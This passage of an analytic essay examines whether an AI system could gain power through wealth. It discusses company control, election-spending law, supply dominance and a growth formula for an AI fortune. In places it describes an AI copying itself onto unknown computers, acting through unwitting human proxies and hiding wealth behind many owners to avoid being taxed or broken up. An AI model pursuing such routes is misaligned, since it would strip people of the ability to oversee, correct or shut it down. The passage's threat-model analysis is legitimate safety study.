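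An AI that belongs to a company shares the company's legal protection, but only while the company wants to keep it running. The government can also act through the company, as it did in June 2026 when it used a letter to take Anthropic's best models off the market. Hostility to AI made the industry's money a liability for some candidates in 2026, and a donation from an AI itself would surely be worse. The American ban on election spending by foreigners doesn't mention AI, but a court would be unlikely to count a program as an American citizen.

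These limits apply to an AI that people can find and switch off. Carlsmith pointed out that an AI that had copied itself onto unknown computers around the world could be very hard to remove. It could also avoid public hostility by acting through people who don't reveal, or don't know, who they are working for.

### A buyer that produces almost everything

The evidence about wealth and power comes from human buyers, nearly all of whom owned a tiny part of the economy around them. Private wealth worldwide is roughly $500 trillion, so a $1 trillion fortune would be 0.2% of it. If someone that rich demands too much, everyone else can refuse to deal with him and get what they need elsewhere. They would have much less choice if one actor, or a group of cooperating AI systems, produced most of the world's food, electricity, medicine and weapons.

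An actor that produced almost everything could get its way by threatening to stop supplying it, without buying anyone's consent. Musk had a little of this power in 2025, when American officials concluded that they could not do without SpaceX. Carlsmith considered a world in which the most capable AI systems seek power and also control most scientific and economic growth, and wrote that "the human position seems to me tenuous". The nearest historical case is the East India Company after it gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The British state could still take away the Company's army, but an actor that produced almost everything might have no stronger state above it.

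This is a serious reason not to extend the historical record to every possible AI. But an AI would have to reach that position first, and while it was still small the usual limits would apply. Suppose it starts with $10 billion, or 0.002% of the world's private wealth, and reinvests everything it earns. If its wealth grows by a factor of 1 + g a year and everyone else's by 3%, the time it needs to reach 10% of the total is about

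t = ln(5,000) / ln[(1 + g) / 1.03]

If the AI's wealth grew 30% a year, faster than almost any investor has managed for long, this would take about 37 years. If its wealth doubled every year, it would take about 13. Governments would have time to notice the fortune and tax it or break it up, unless the AI hid it behind many separate owners.

The calculation assumes that the AI has to grow from a small private fortune. If people instead give AI systems control of factories, banks and armies because the systems do the work better, AI could dominate production much sooner without owning any of it. Karnofsky expected people to do most of the work of making AI numerous and powerful, because it would be profitable. If people hand over control this way, limits on what money can buy would give little protection, and much more would depend on whether people kept the ability to take back control.
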